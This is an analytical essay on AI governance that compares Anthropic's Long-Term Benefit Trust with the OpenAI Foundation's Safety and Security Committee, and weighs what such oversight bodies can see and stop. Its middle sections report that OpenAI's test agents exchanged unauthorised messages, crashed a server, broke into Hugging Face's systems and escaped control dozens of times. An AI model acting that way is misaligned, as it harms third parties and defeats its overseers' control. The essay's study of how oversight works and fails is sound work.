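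According to Anthropic's registration statement, employees hold their own class of stock, which gives them no claim on profits and lets them vote on only a few matters, presumably including this one. The seven founders cannot hold this stock.

Of the board's seven seats, the one subject to this check gives the trust its majority. Suppose that director helps approve a launch that the trustees consider reckless, and they want to appoint someone else. If the nominating committee objects and employees side with the director, the director stays. The trust can still replace its other three directors, but that won't restore its majority.

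Mowshowitz concludes that the founders, together with the employees, can overrule the trust. That fairly describes a fight over the designated seat, though the founders don't control every step. One of them, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee, but the committee as a whole must object and the employees must agree. The procedure also seems to let them block the trust's choice but not install their own.

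Before the listing, critics worried more about investors. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, AI Lab Watch complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the terms for doing so. It saw no public evidence that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

The terms reported since make it unlikely that investors could end the trust. Once the founders' special stock is gone, ending it would take either 85 percent of ordinary stockholders or a decision by the trust itself with the board's approval. Anyone with slightly more than 15 percent of the votes could block a stockholder vote to end it. If the 85 percent is a share of all stock, not just the stock voted, even a unanimous vote would fail at a meeting with 80 percent turnout.

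That stage may be far off. The founders can give up their special stock ten years after the listing, and they lose it automatically if fewer than three of them remain. Until then they hold 50.1 percent of the general vote, but under Delaware's default rules they cannot amend the charter with that majority alone. The board must first propose the amendment, and any class of stock whose special rights it would weaken votes separately. Under these rules, stripping the trust of its powers would need the approval of the directors it elects and its own consent. A company can write exceptions into its charter, and the 85 percent rule is presumably one.

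Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, justified letting stockholders overrule the trustees by calling the trust an experiment. The supermajority needed to do so would rise as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

Some check on the trustees is easy to defend, because they choose their own successors and no stockholder or voter can dismiss them. If the trust picks directors by majority vote, two people can choose most of the board of one of the world's most powerful AI companies whenever the trust has only three members.

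It is less obvious that employees should decide. They know the models and the directors better than any investor does, and many joined because of the company's mission. But most also own ordinary shares, which would lose value in a long halt. TechCrunch's article, as 凤凰网 relays it, suggests that Anthropic has written into its rules the kind of power that OpenAI's employees used in 2023. A vote on one seat is at least milder than a threat by the whole staff to resign. A delay might address the same worry while weakening the trust less. The nominating committee could hold up the trust's choice for three months and publish its objections, but after that the trustees could insist on their choice.

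### The OpenAI Foundation's power over directors

On paper the OpenAI Foundation has a stronger hand than Anthropic's trust, because it can replace all of OpenAI Group's directors without asking employees.

| Who | Power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Elects and removes 4 of 7 directors | One of the four seats can go to an employee vote |
| Anthropic's employees | Settle a dispute over that seat | Only if the nominating committee objects |
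| Anthropic's founders | Fill the other 3 seats | Lose this power if fewer than three founders remain |
| Anthropic's ordinary stockholders | Can end the trust | Need 85%, after the founders' special stock is gone |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and replaces all of OpenAI Group's directors | Most of its own directors hold those seats |

The Foundation would find it awkward to use its power to remove the Group's board, because all but two of the Foundation's directors, probably nine of eleven, also sit on that board. Removal would take six votes, so even if the other two directors both voted for it, at least four would have to vote to remove themselves and their colleagues. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, can remove a director without losing anything themselves.

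The Foundation's board is also the body most likely to override its own Safety and Security Committee. The committee probably has five of the board's eleven directors, which leaves a majority of six outside it. If the committee voted unanimously to halt a model, those six could replace its members, unless the bylaws prevent it, and the new members could lift the halt. The attorneys general of California and Delaware would have grounds to object, because the agreement with them protects the committee's power to order a halt, but the model could reach customers before they acted. OpenAI could prevent this with one sentence in the committee's charter barring membership changes during a halt, provided the same six directors could not delete it.

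## What have AI oversight boards done with their powers so far?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the only AI oversight body publicly known to have delayed a model. The evidence is brief testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter, on 12 May 2026 in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript: "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Kolter added that the committee had often asked for information or more data before its final review, and that these requests had also delayed models. He said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

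Kolter had been much less open six months earlier. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that he would not say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The main fact about the committee's record became public only because a co-founder sued OpenAI over a different issue.

### Two delays and no pushback

OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, and it has published no votes. It is also unclear whether the delays came before or after October 2025, when the agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware put the committee's powers in writing. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had.

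The lack of pushback suggests that neither delay was a contested safety decision, because someone who stood to lose a lot would normally have objected. Kolter's description would fit a delay of a few days to finish a test. It would also fit a committee that asks for a delay only when it expects management to agree, much as the Fed's chair may avoid proposing anything that would fail. Alternatively, executives may have accepted two expensive delays because they respected the committee, which would be the best evidence so far that such a body works. Kolter's testimony is too brief to show which explanation is right, and he was describing his own committee.

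He also spoke of *requesting* delays. According to Stokel-Walker, the agreement with California lets the committee require them, even for a model that would otherwise meet the company's own safety thresholds. Management can turn down a request, but it is not known to have refused any from the committee, so the difference between requesting and requiring a delay remains untested.

The informal delays may be more informative about how the committee works. A request for data needs no majority, so a single worried member may be able to slow a launch by asking a good question, but only if OpenAI waits for the answer. Kolter said that requests made before the "final review" caused delays, which suggests that OpenAI normally waits, whatever its unpublished rules require. If so, the committee would have more influence in practice than the power to intervene alone would give it. But his remark doesn't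 show that OpenAI would still wait if the committee were deadlocked and the chief executive wanted to go ahead.

The committee's other known work dates mostly from 2024. It spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety and security practices, and OpenAI adopted its recommendations. It also reviewed the safety tests for o1, a model OpenAI released that September.

### The July 2026 break-in

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models.

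The incident is the best public test of what the committee is told. In 2024, OpenAI promised the committee regular technical reports and contact with its safety and security teams, in addition to briefings on major releases. Kolter can also see the information the company's board gets about safety decisions. All of this comes from the company's own staff, so the committee depends on them to recognise a problem and report it.

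The table sets out the main events, with the dates up to 7 July taken from Not For Private Gain's review.

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI | What is public about the committee's part |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Test agents begin to exchange messages without authorisation | Nothing |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test, but advise that stopping it "was not required" | Nothing |
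| 7 July | Tests resume, three days after agents crashed an internal server | Nothing |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the break-in | It oversees the review, and the company briefs it "regularly" on new controls |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it is slowing work on its next major model, Astra | No known decision |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had paused | No known decision |
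| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra | No published vote |

OpenAI (2026) did not say in its July disclosure when the committee first learned of the problem. If members heard about it on 27 June, they had ten days to object before the tests resumed, but if they heard only after the break-in, they had no chance to prevent the break-in. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

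Accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. In its July disclosure, OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. Not For Private Gain, citing Reuters, writes that OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible, and realised this only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. If the committee's first briefing resembled the July disclosure, its members may have thought the company's monitoring had worked better than it had.

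A power to stop releases would not have helped much here. The most capable model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the committee would not have reviewed it for launch. The committee's mandate also covers how OpenAI develops models, and it could have set conditions on internal tests. But every use of its powers that Kolter described involved delaying a model, and a committee that mainly reviews finished models will discover this kind of danger too late.

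### Who decided to slow down Astra?

After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its security, and held back certain larger runs for longer. On 7 August it also slowed development of Astra because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

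OpenAI attributed the slowdown to its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. Altman publicly defended the slowdown as something the company had always promised. It is unclear whether the committee insisted on it, approved it or only heard about it.

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI released Astra with extra protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news item uploaded by a user of the site, says the committee had the final say over this release. It adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by 10 September, and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his position. If the item is right, the committee cleared Astra, but outsiders don't know whether any member objected.

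The committee could have noticed one apparent lapse without a briefing, from the date on OpenAI's safety framework. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that the committee would approve this document, the Preparedness Framework, which calls for a review at least once a year and an update before any model reaches the Critical level. Not For Private Gain found that the version in force just before Astra's release dated from April 2025 and set out no specific safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI had promised an update in August, but it was already choosing safeguards for Astra by then. Committee members may have pressed for an earlier update in private.

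California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court has tested these allegations yet.

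The gap between the two numbers raises the question of whether the committee knew of all 80 cases. Either it did and let the testing continue, or it knew of only some and the company was not telling it enough. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding details from the attorney general despite his subpoenas, though a committee inside the organisation may well have had better access than he did.

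OpenAI's first annual report on its mission could answer some of these questions. The company's agreements with the attorneys general require a report at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026, but OpenAI does not seem to have published it by early December. Not For Private Gain wants the report to explain what the committee knew before the break-in, when the committee has delayed models, and how much money and staff it has.

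### Part-time members without known staff

Two advocacy groups, Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, wrote Not For Private Gain's review. They doubt that part-time directors with no known staff can oversee a company with this many incidents. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who contributed to the review, had told O'Brien in November 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire people.

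Staff matter because of the volume of evidence. The agents in the July incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 194 hours to review them, or nearly five working weeks. No director with another job can do that before a vote, so someone has to choose what the committee sees. At present that person is probably an employee of the company the committee oversees.

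The OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's lawyer argued the new hires worked mainly on grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, gave a similar account at the trial. He testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

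OpenAI can reasonably answer that safety researchers belong where the models are. The company must also provide the Foundation with people and resources for free, so the committee may have help that outsiders can't see. But an engineer lent by the company, unlike one the committee hired itself, goes back to the same managers after the review and might hesitate to embarrass them.

The critics' other main complaint is that the Foundation's board and the company's board have almost all the same members. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Some directors also do business with OpenAI. D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major customer. This gives him a commercial reason to want new models released on time, whether or not it affects his judgement.

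Christiano's appointment in September 2026 raised the number of directors who sit only on the Foundation's board from one to two. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreements, calls this the bare minimum, because the agreements required a second such director by late October. It also suggests that the timing, soon after the break-in, had to do with publicity.

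The OpenAI Foundation wrote of Christiano's appointment that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". His knowledge probably matters more than the extra independent vote. He has evaluated frontier models for the US government, so he can judge whether a test was hard enough or whether a briefing left something out. Christiano wrote that the committee's other members took the risks seriously, but that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify. So far, outsiders can verify very little of the committee's work.

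### Why executives may tell a strict board less

A stricter board can end up with less information. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, 2007) explains why, using a model of company directors who both advise and monitor the chief executive. Directors give better advice when the chief executive tells them more, but the same information helps them interfere with plans the chief executive wants to keep. A chief executive who expects tough monitoring may therefore withhold information and forgo the advice. Shareholders can then be better off with a board that is friendlier to management, because the chief executive will tell it more.

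In a simplified version for an AI board, suppose an executive discovers a serious fault in a model shortly before launch. The board will learn of the fault only if the executive reports it. Reporting it brings the executive advice worth 10 points, but a halt would lose them 40. The executive therefore reports the fault only if the chance of a halt is at most 25 percent, since 0.25 × 40 = 10. A lenient board that halts 20 percent of the faulty models it knows about will stop more faulty models than a strict board that would halt 60 percent, because executives will report every fault to the lenient board and none to the strict one.

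Suppose the board has its own staff, who can read the test logs and would find 30 percent of faults unaided. If they find a fault the executive hid, the executive loses 30 points in addition to the loss from any halt. With the strict board, the executive loses 14 points on balance by telling (0.6 × 40 − 10) and 16.2 on average by hiding the fault (0.3 × (0.6 × 40 + 30)), so the executive tells the board.

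| Share of known faults for which the board orders a halt | Faulty models stopped, no independent staff | Faulty models stopped, with independent staff |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 90% | 0% | 27% |

The staff find fewer than a third of the faults, but that is enough to make hiding the rest too risky for the executive. If the board halts 90 percent of faulty models, the executive still stays silent, and the board would need staff who could find about 40 percent of faults. The numbers are invented, and real executives should be more forthcoming because they have legal duties and consciences. But the example suggests that a board should get its own sources of information before it becomes stricter, or at least at the same time.

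By this reasoning, Christiano's appointment could lead executives to tell the committee either more or less. He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three years, so executives may expect him to favour more halts, which would be a reason to share less. But he also makes a misleading briefing riskier, and his advice on a difficult safety problem is worth having, so they also have reasons to share more.

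The theory partly supports the overlap between OpenAI's boards. Executives have to tell the company's directors a lot to run the business, and directors who also sit on the committee bring that knowledge with them. A committee of outsiders only would be more independent but might learn less, unless it had a right to see the evidence. Kolter and Christiano have a limited version of that right as observers at the company's board meetings.

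However, concealment is probably not the main explanation for what happened before the July break-in. Staff saw the agents' messages in May but didn't understand their significance, so executives had no warning to pass on. Evaluators reporting to the committee would have helped only if they had examined the raw evidence themselves and understood it better than OpenAI's staff did.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes a pilot in which four outside research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the pilot appears much more restrictive. The most important detail for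 the committee is whether the assessors can bring a worrying result directly to its members. If findings go through management first, executives can decide when the committee hears about them and how serious they sound.

### Anthropic and the other developers

There is no public evidence that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, its board or its safety and risk committee has ever halted or delayed a model. They had reasons to consider doing so in the summer of 2026. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into other organisations' systems during tests, though the incidents were less serious than OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said a pause on its most capable models would not be required as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. It is unknown whether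 the directors or the trustees discussed that position before Anthropic announced it.

A lack of reported delays is only weak evidence that none took place, since OpenAI's two delays stayed secret until a trial. If there was a 50 percent chance that Anthropic's board had ever delayed a model, and one in five such delays becomes public, then hearing of none should lower the estimate only to 44 percent.

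Outsiders can infer more from silence about the trust's power over directors, because a director's removal is hard to hide, especially now that Anthropic is a listed company. The trust has filled board seats but is not known to have removed anyone. If it has influenced a release, it probably did so through its choice of directors or in private conversations with them.

No comparable body at another large developer is known to have stopped a model either. Meta's models also hacked into real systems during testing, but Meta has not announced a body that could have paused them.
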